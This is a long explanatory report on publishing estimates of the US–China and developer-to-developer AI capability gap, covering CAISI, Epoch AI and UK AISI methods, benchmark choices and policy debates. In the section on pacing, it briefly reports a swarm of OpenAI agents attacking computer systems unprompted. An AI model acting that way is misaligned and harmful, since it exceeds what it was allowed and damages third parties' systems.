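# Whether to publish estimates of who is ahead in AI

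## Who publishes estimates of relative standing, and why it is disputed

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems for the US Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American AI models by about eight months. V4 Pro, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields, including cyber security and mathematics. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old.

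CAISI's figure is an estimate of relative standing, meaning how capable one developer's or country's AI systems are compared with another's. Eight months and two months are far apart, so the estimate's accuracy is in question. Even if everyone agreed on the number, they could still disagree about whether CAISI should have published it. The US government could have had the estimate without DeepSeek or OpenAI reading it. Once the figure is public, the developers and their governments can act on it. A company may hurry if it learns that its lead is small or that it is behind. But officials, investors and voters will hold some belief about who is ahead in any case, and an unpublished estimate can't correct mistaken beliefs.

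### The publishers

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres and runs its own tests. In *Making sense of AI*, it says it aims to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", names readers from governments to entrepreneurs, and promises to publish its research by default. Donors pay for most of the work. *Our funding* lists roughly $50 million in large donations with stated amounts, of which about $48 million came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch also has contracts with companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and keeps part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies. It has failed at least once to disclose funding properly. In *What is Epoch*, it admits that while building a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money, it told contributors about the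 funding only if they asked. Epoch compares countries as part of tracking progress, though nobody has instructed it to, and estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

CAISI, by contrast, has explicit orders to compare. It is a publicly funded body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name and tasks in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI is to assess American and "adversary" AI systems and "the state of international AI competition". It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a form of advocacy that fits awkwardly with impartial assessment. Carvao (2025), in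 *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, read the change of name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

It is not entirely clear whether CAISI also has orders to *publish* its comparisons. The White House repeated the comparison task in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the archived text, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the instruction to "publish" evaluations of Chinese models is qualified by "as appropriate" and concerns censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The passage on American and adversary capabilities calls for assessments but does not mention publication. Two months later, NIST's press release for CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, described the plan as directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier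 models, omitting "as appropriate." In the same release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The May 2026 evaluation contains no similar statement, and in it CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a government body. Its entry on the government's website places it in the Cabinet Office, but its own site names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission, which doesn't mention national rivalry, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its best-known comparison also concerns a risk, namely how soon anyone can download a model that is good at hacking. AISI and CAISI do work together, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation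 of a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

The AI Index is a yearly compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. It is written for policymakers and the general public, and comparison between countries is one of its many subjects. The AI Index and Epoch are not wholly separate sources, since they have worked together on the cost of AI development. The press also gives weight to Stanford's name. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites a report from the institute, along with unnamed experts, for the view that China appears to be erasing the American lead.

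Artificial Analysis is a private company whose product is comparison. In *The benchmark of AI*, it names investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Ng, and describes its audience as developers and companies choosing among models, cloud services and chips. Rankings are useful to these buyers whatever their effect on international rivalry. The public website is free to read, but the company also advertised premium market reports and custom benchmarking for business customers in a 2025 quarterly report (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

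### Three comparisons that people run together

The question "who is ahead?" can refer to companies, to countries or to ways of releasing a model.

A comparison of developers sets one company against another, and the two may well be in the same city. Artificial Analysis ranks models in this way. Epoch does something similar for resources: in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included the finding that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. (That is a comparison of what goes into AI systems. Relative standing, strictly, concerns what the systems can do.)

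Comparisons of the United States with China usually use only the best released model from each country. China's best model may come from DeepSeek at one point and from Moonshot or Alibaba a few months later, so the gap between the countries can shrink while a given Chinese company falls further behind.

The remaining comparison is between open-weight and closed models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through an interface it controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

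The comparison by country and the comparison by release are easy to confuse because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed models American. Both of the open-weight models in that AISI finding, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, came from China. But there are exceptions in Epoch's data for 2025, which include gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Max, a closed model from Alibaba. If an American company released the weights of its best model, the open-weight gap would close without any progress by China.

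Reporters sometimes treat an estimate for open-weight models as an estimate for Eastern ones. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. A few paragraphs later, it used the same figure as the starting point for the gap between Eastern and Western models, which it expected to grow to nine months.

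People also confuse capability with other advantages in a national rivalry. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, lists the usual claims that China has more engineers, more data and about twice America's electricity generation, and that it is good at putting AI to use. Qian thinks several of these claims are factually wrong and most are irrelevant, since cheap power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Whether or not Qian is right, an estimate of relative standing covers what the models can do at a given date, while a forecast of who will lead in 2030 has to consider much more than that.

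### Being ahead and being able

A statement about what one model can do is different from an estimate of relative standing, even when both come from the same test. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, a result that does not depend on how other models perform. The eight-month lag compares V4 Pro with its American rivals, so a new release from either side can change it immediately.

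Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, The Korea Times reported, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. The fall in rank did not leave businesses that already relied on Kimi K3 any worse off.

A model can also lead the field and still fall short of a fixed standard. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, even though the six included the two models at the top of its capability index. The difference between rank and ability matters when deciding what to publish. A government that wants to warn hospitals or banks about an AI system that can break into networks has to describe the system's abilities, but it does not strictly have to say how competing systems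 rank.

### Lag, score gap, near parity, contest

The word *frontier* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date. Published estimates usually count only released systems, because outsiders can rarely test unreleased ones.

A *lag* is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same measured capability. CAISI's eight months is a lag. A *score gap* is a difference in points or per cent on one test or index at one date. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a score gap in October 2026 when it said Chinese models were just 3 per cent behind. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark, as 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best.

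The two units can leave a reader with very different impressions. Three per cent sounds like a tie, while eight months sounds like a long way behind in a field that moves this fast. Converting one into the other requires knowing how quickly the leader's score was rising. Less than eight weeks after the Bloomberg figure, Tom's Hardware reported a lag of up to nine months and a score gap of 65 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. New models had come out in the meantime and the tests were different, so the two reports do not strictly contradict each other, though someone who read only the headlines would have thought they did.

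*Near parity* is a gap so small that a little extra effort could change who leads. A score alone can't establish it, because it is partly a judgement about effort. The analyst behind the 3 per cent figure called the DeepSeek model's performance "comparable" to that of the leading American systems, but only three of the top fifteen models on the same benchmark were Chinese.

In economics, a *contest* is a situation in which several parties want a prize they cannot all have, and each can raise its chance of winning by spending money or effort. In AI, a developer may also sacrifice safety by testing less to gain time. American policy already uses the language of contests. The full title of the Action Plan begins "Winning the Race", and Breaking Defense read the document as framing AI as a winner-take-all competition between great powers. It is debatable whether AI development has a single prize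 of that sort, and much of the worry about publishing the gap depends on whether it does.

### The two cases in brief

One argument for publishing estimates is that people already make decisions based on beliefs about the gap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for *pacing*, deliberately slowing frontier development to leave time for safety work, and wrote that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. If he is right, somebody has to know how large the lead is, and the public has a claim to check the figure because it lives with the result. Without outside measurement, the numbers come from developers, who have an incentive to overstate their own standing. DeepSeek's estimate of two months, compared with CAISI's eight, suggests that this happens. False beliefs about rivals can also last for years. Qian asked people in Washington how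 far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer, and found that talk of China "catching up" persisted through a year of evaluations that put it behind. Published estimates are also useful outside government. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI coupled its open-weight figure with a warning that cyber defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

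The case against publication is that even an accurate estimate may lead rivals to act in harmful ways. If AI development is a contest, rivals who learn that they are nearly level may conclude that slightly less caution might decide who wins, and in some formal models they respond by cutting safety. If the gap is wide, the side that is behind, or its government, may treat the figure as a reason to push to catch up. The publisher cannot choose its readers, so an estimate meant to calm one government may alarm another. It also cannot control how politicians use the result. Lutnick, for example, presented CAISI's 2025 findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Publication may also fail to deliver the promised correction of false beliefs. Qian thinks numbers are useful but do not drive decisions, because the people who fear losing to China want the lead to be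 as large as possible, whatever its present size. If so, a published lead of eight months would not persuade them that it was safe to slow down, but DeepSeek and its government would still have seen the figure.

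## How the gap is measured and why the figures disagree

Estimates published in the spring and summer of 2026 put Chinese or open-weight models anywhere from two to eight months behind. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone span that range. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, but two months when it went by DeepSeek's test results. DeepSeek itself placed V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

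The table lists these with the other main estimates, including two for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model to older American ones without stating a lag, so the table shows the number of months between their release dates.

| Publisher | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
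| DeepSeek | V4 with the leading models | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking only | June 2026 | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two open-weight models with closed ones, hacking only | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model with best American | average, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
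| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model with best closed | average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

### From right and wrong answers to months

CAISI takes its approach from item response theory, a statistical method that infers test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed it for exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

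*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function, which equals one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the grid of results, which in May 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

Two of CAISI's choices affect the result before any fitting starts. It gives equal weight to each of its five fields, and to each benchmark within a field, so a field with three benchmarks counts no more than a field with one. It also limits how many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, a model may use. On long tasks, a model with more tokens can try more approaches and fix more of its mistakes. CAISI allowed every model a million weighted tokens per task on its hardest software and hacking tests and half a million on another software test, and ran all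 the models with the same supporting program.

The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities (θ), because the task's difficulty (δ) cancels. CAISI publishes abilities on a stretched version of this scale, where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds, according to its July summary of the GLM-5.2 results (CAISI, 2026).

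In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds. The scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each have a margin of error of 28 points at 95 per cent confidence. If those errors are independent, the true factor between the two models could be anything from 11 to 18.

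The benchmark averages show a smaller gap than the factor of 14. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 Pro solved 32 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were only about five times as high. Averaging hides some of the difference because it includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither can. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and doctoral-level problems, the odds ratio is only 1.3. Averaging probably can't explain a ratio that small. More likely, a single ability score overstates the gap between the two models in science.

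To estimate the lag in time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits straight trend lines to the frontier models. The lag is how much earlier American models reached the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro's score of 800 is roughly what the leading American models had reached when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Epoch's index and its new statistics

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks in an attempt to keep a single scale as individual tests saturate. Epoch AI uses the results of models that took several of the tests to work out which tests are harder.

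The formula in Epoch AI's methodology is close to CAISI's, applied to a model's score on a whole benchmark, with one extra number:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Even when two benchmarks are equally difficult, the same rise in score can require a larger gain in capability on one than on the other. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. CAISI's simpler version assumes that all tasks have the same slope.

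Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them.

Epoch has also changed how it handles uncertainty. Its analysis of data from 1 September 2026 used bootstrapping. It drew random samples from its collection of benchmark scores, refitted the index to each sample and measured how much the results varied. The current version is Bayesian. It starts from a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and works out how probable each combination is given the scores. The published ECI is the average of the resulting distribution, with an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value under the statistical model's assumptions. An AI model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. Epoch calculated both of the lags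 in the table before it switched to the Bayesian method.

### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI measured China's lag behind the United States for each day. It took the best Chinese score on that day and found the last date on which the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

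The open-weight estimate is more puzzling because its two figures don't seem to match. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of eight points and four months. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months, not four. At the 15 points a year that Epoch AI reported in a different analysis, they would take about six and a half.

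Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. It compared the open-weight model with older closed models in many bootstrap samples, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. An open-weight model could therefore count as caught up even if it was very probably worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

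The remaining difference of about a month is well within the error. The 90 per cent interval for the score gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and at 14 points a year, a seven-point gap equals six months. Progress also comes in jumps, when companies release models, so a yearly average is a rough guide to any particular period. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

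Under the 5 per cent rule, noisier scores shorten the estimated lag, because they make it easier for a weaker model to come out ahead in a few samples. It seems best to read four months as a low estimate, close to the smallest lag that the data can't rule out. Six months is nearer to what most people mean by "behind".

A score gap in per cent is even harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reportedly put the American lead at 2.7 per cent, but such a number may mean little. CAISI and Epoch AI both scored V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. V4 Pro is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale (800 against 1260) and 6 per cent below it on Epoch AI's (149.2 against 158.7). Neither figure is wrong, because zero on these scales is a matter of convention, as it is in Celsius, and the percentage depends on where the publisher put it.

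### The summer's readings

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, brought China closer than V4 Pro had. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, it scored 157.3, about five points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Applying Epoch's one-point rule to that table gives a lag of a little over four months on the day of release. Dividing the score gap by 14 points a year gives the same lag, unlike in the open-weight case, where the two methods disagree.

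By 1 September the lag had grown to six months because no Chinese developer had released anything better than Kimi K3. The lag on a single day thus depends a good deal on whether a developer has just released a model, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's averages across many days. Error in the score also matters. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and its lag at release would be about five months at the low end and under three at the high end.

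Later revisions can also change a lag, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, and under the one-point rule a small change in score can move the lag by months. In the data behind Epoch's seven-month average, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, and no Chinese model was close enough to tie with o3. That put China seven and a half months behind on 1 December 2025. In the September 2026 table, the same two models are 0.6 points apart, which the rule treats as a tie, so the lag for that date falls to under six months. The next American leader, o3-pro, is 1.04 points ahead of V3.2. If that gap had been 0.05 points smaller, the lag would have been under four months.

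The two government institutes also tested Kimi K3, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as significantly below the newest American models and gives no lag in months. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

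The other test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider error margin than the others because it is based on this benchmark alone. Scores on the same benchmark can also vary between reports, as GLM-5.2 got 24 per cent on ExploitBench here and 21 per cent in CAISI's report earlier in the month.

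### Which developer leads

The lead changes much faster between companies than between countries. According to the scores in Epoch AI's table, it changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a record. Google took the lead twice in 2025, for 16 days in spring and 23 days in late autumn.

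Some of these changes in the lead may not be real. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, the margin was 0.3 points, and both models' scores had error intervals several points wide. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level that summer, and the index was not precise enough to show which was ahead.

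In the same table, the American lead came from only two companies. On 1 September Moonshot's best model scored 157.3, compared with 157.1 for Google's, 156.2 for xAI's and 155.2 for Meta's. These differences are small enough to be noise, but China's leading company was at least level with three of the five main American developers, even though China was six months "behind".

### Choosing the tests

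CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4 Pro comes mostly from three of its nine benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, and includes OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall score of 749 was close to V4 Pro's 800.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 44 | 41 |
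| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 74 | 73 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | no result |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 92 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by at most seven points on the other six benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only one cyber benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so when each field is weighted equally, the three benchmarks with the largest gaps carry half the total weight. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber result from a subset of the puzzles. A suite with more weight on science and less on cyber would have produced a shorter lag, and DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks did produce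 a shorter one.

Which selection is fairer depends partly on contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them. Developers can also tune a model towards well-known public tests without using the actual questions. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily towards public ones. It warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too small. The pattern in the table looks similar. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, is private, and only a few outside parties have received ARC-AGI-2's questions.

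But GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern. If DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public tests and OpenAI had not done the same with its model, V4 Pro should beat GPT-5.4 mini on those tests and lose the advantage on private ones. But V4 Pro has a clear edge only in mathematics. It does slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, and the two models are within a point of each other on two public tests outside mathematics. Perhaps both companies tuned their models, or perhaps several of the public tests are now too easy to separate a good model from the best one. Contamination may have lengthened V4 Pro's measured lag, but this table is weak evidence for it.

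The case against Z.ai's claims is somewhat stronger. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60 per cent. The same two models were only four points apart on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

Small decisions about how to run a test also affect the scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The set of tests also changed between May and July. The GLM-5.2 results include no test of abstract reasoning, and ExploitBench is new. The drop from V4 Pro's eight months to GLM-5.2's six therefore doesn't show that China gained two months, because the two figures come from different sets of tests.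 Epoch's scores don't show such a gain either. By the one-point rule, both models were between six and seven months behind when they came out.

### Unreleased models, copied skills and cost

Companies sometimes withhold their best models for commercial reasons or because they consider them dangerous. Epoch AI lists this as a second reason why its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so a comparison of countries could be biased in either direction, though it probably favors whichever side releases sooner.

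CAISI has better access than most outsiders. Its July comparison included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Transformer had described that spring as unreleased. Including it mattered most on ExploitBench, where it beat GPT-5.5 by 57 per cent to 41. It was about level with GPT-5.5 on PortBench and slightly behind on the hacking puzzles. CAISI also tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is sensible for measuring what American companies have built, but less informative about what ordinary customers can get, since the public versions keep those safeguards.

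The measured gap also doesn't show whether the follower learned from the leader. A developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice known as distillation, and so acquire some of the rival's skill at lower cost. Epoch AI fits its index only to benchmark results, and CAISI's formula has no term for where an ability came from. The origin makes no difference to a bank worried about hackers, but it may matter a lot for a forecast of who will lead next year. A company that depends on copying could stay four months behind indefinitely without being able to overtake, and would fall back if the leader cut off access.

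The lags also leave out cost. CAISI reported it separately, comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that was similar in both performance and price per token. On problems that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI's fixed budgets are equal in tokens, not dollars. If a Chinese model costs less per token than the American leader, a user can let it work longer or try again more often for the same money, which might close part of the gap on long tasks. Eight months may therefore be an overestimate for someone deciding which model to buy, or estimating what a criminal group could afford.

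### A government agency grading its rival

An agency that must also defend American companies against foreign regulation could bias its estimate of the lag without falsifying anything, by favouring fields in which American models are strong. CAISI built two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, and one of the two, PortBench, is private. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents DeepSeek and other outsiders from checking whether they are fair.

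CAISI replies that it committed to its overall suite of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. If so, it could not have tried twenty tests and kept the nine that suited it, a safeguard that developers who pick their own benchmarks rarely offer. This answers only part of the objection, because an evaluator can guess beforehand where a rival will be weak. CAISI also does not say when it fixed the list, so outsiders cannot check this. And the reply appears in the caption of a chart whose right half was selected by results, since CAISI describes that half as containing benchmarks from its suite on which V4 Pro lags.

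The way CAISI ran the tests shows little sign of bias. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, after first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup worked. It also used Z.ai's own prompt, which raised a Chinese model's scores. And it reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models, a finding that a biased tester would be unlikely to look for.

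The best check on CAISI's result comes from Epoch AI, which uses a different formula and different tests. It scored V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150, almost exactly the relative positions CAISI had found. CAISI's result for V4 Pro therefore looks sound, but its broader claim that the American frontier leads the Chinese one by roughly eight months is less well supported. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model *it had evaluated*, and two Chinese models released earlier that April, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, score slightly higher in Epoch's table. The differences are within the margin of error, but if Kimi K2.6 was China's best model at the time, China was about five months behind by the one-point rule.

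An agency's choice of what to publish can also mislead. CAISI's (2025) evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking gave no lag in months. Alongside capability scores, it reported that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1. Neither figure measures the model's capability, though both may well interest the American government. The GLM-5.2 report covers only capability and security.

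Others also decide whether CAISI may publish at all. In June 2026 the blogger thezvi reported, in a one-line item in *AI #172*, that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. CAISI published again in July, so any such order either did not last or did not cover everything. If officials could release only the evaluations that suited them, the public would get a distorted picture of the gap even if every published number were correct.

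## Decisions that depend on the size of the gap

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it made part of that promise depend on how far ahead it is. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic will hold back a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

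Anthropic's reason is that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another reason. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the announcement would have forced it to take burdensome precautions or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause alone.

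The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant, and it acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence of a lead, so it doesn't have to wait if it is unsure, and it can proceed once it stops believing it has the lead. Better information about rivals should therefore make a pause more likely, at least in principle. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* softens this by adding that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

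Published estimates of the gap between countries are little help here, because the competitor may well be OpenAI. Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 by less than a point. The clause also depends on what rivals *will soon develop*, whereas published estimates mostly cover models already on the market. Anthropic would learn more from seeing OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models, but neither company has much reason to show them. An outside body with access to several developers could perhaps tell each one privately whether it was well ahead.

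But then nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it was keeping its word. The policy does require Anthropic to compare its capabilities and precautions with other developers' in a public report, possibly with redactions, if it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from those developers' models. So Anthropic may end up publishing its own estimate of where it stands relative to other developers when it has an obvious interest in the answer.

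### Slowing down within the lead over China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

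The size of the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's influential 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, had already described a lead as a safety margin. It argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", since a close race would force both sides to abandon caution.

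Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Epoch's average lag for China is seven months. If the lead really is the limit, democracies can't get even one extra year alone, and would need either a much wider lead or an agreement with China. Any reader can make this comparison because Epoch's estimate is published. An agreement may be hard to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one.

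The other route is to widen the lead, but if America does this by going faster, dangerous systems arrive sooner, and it may lose the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei sees a similar tension for his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

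This decision needs a public figure. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and legislators and voters can't weigh such a law if the main objection to it depends on a number they aren't allowed to see. A rough estimate, that the lead is more than a few months and probably less than a year, would be enough for most of the debate.

### What Chinese AI would do if America slowed

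Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace while American ones slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk disputes this. It puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a similar comparison, with a water-skier who can briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it.

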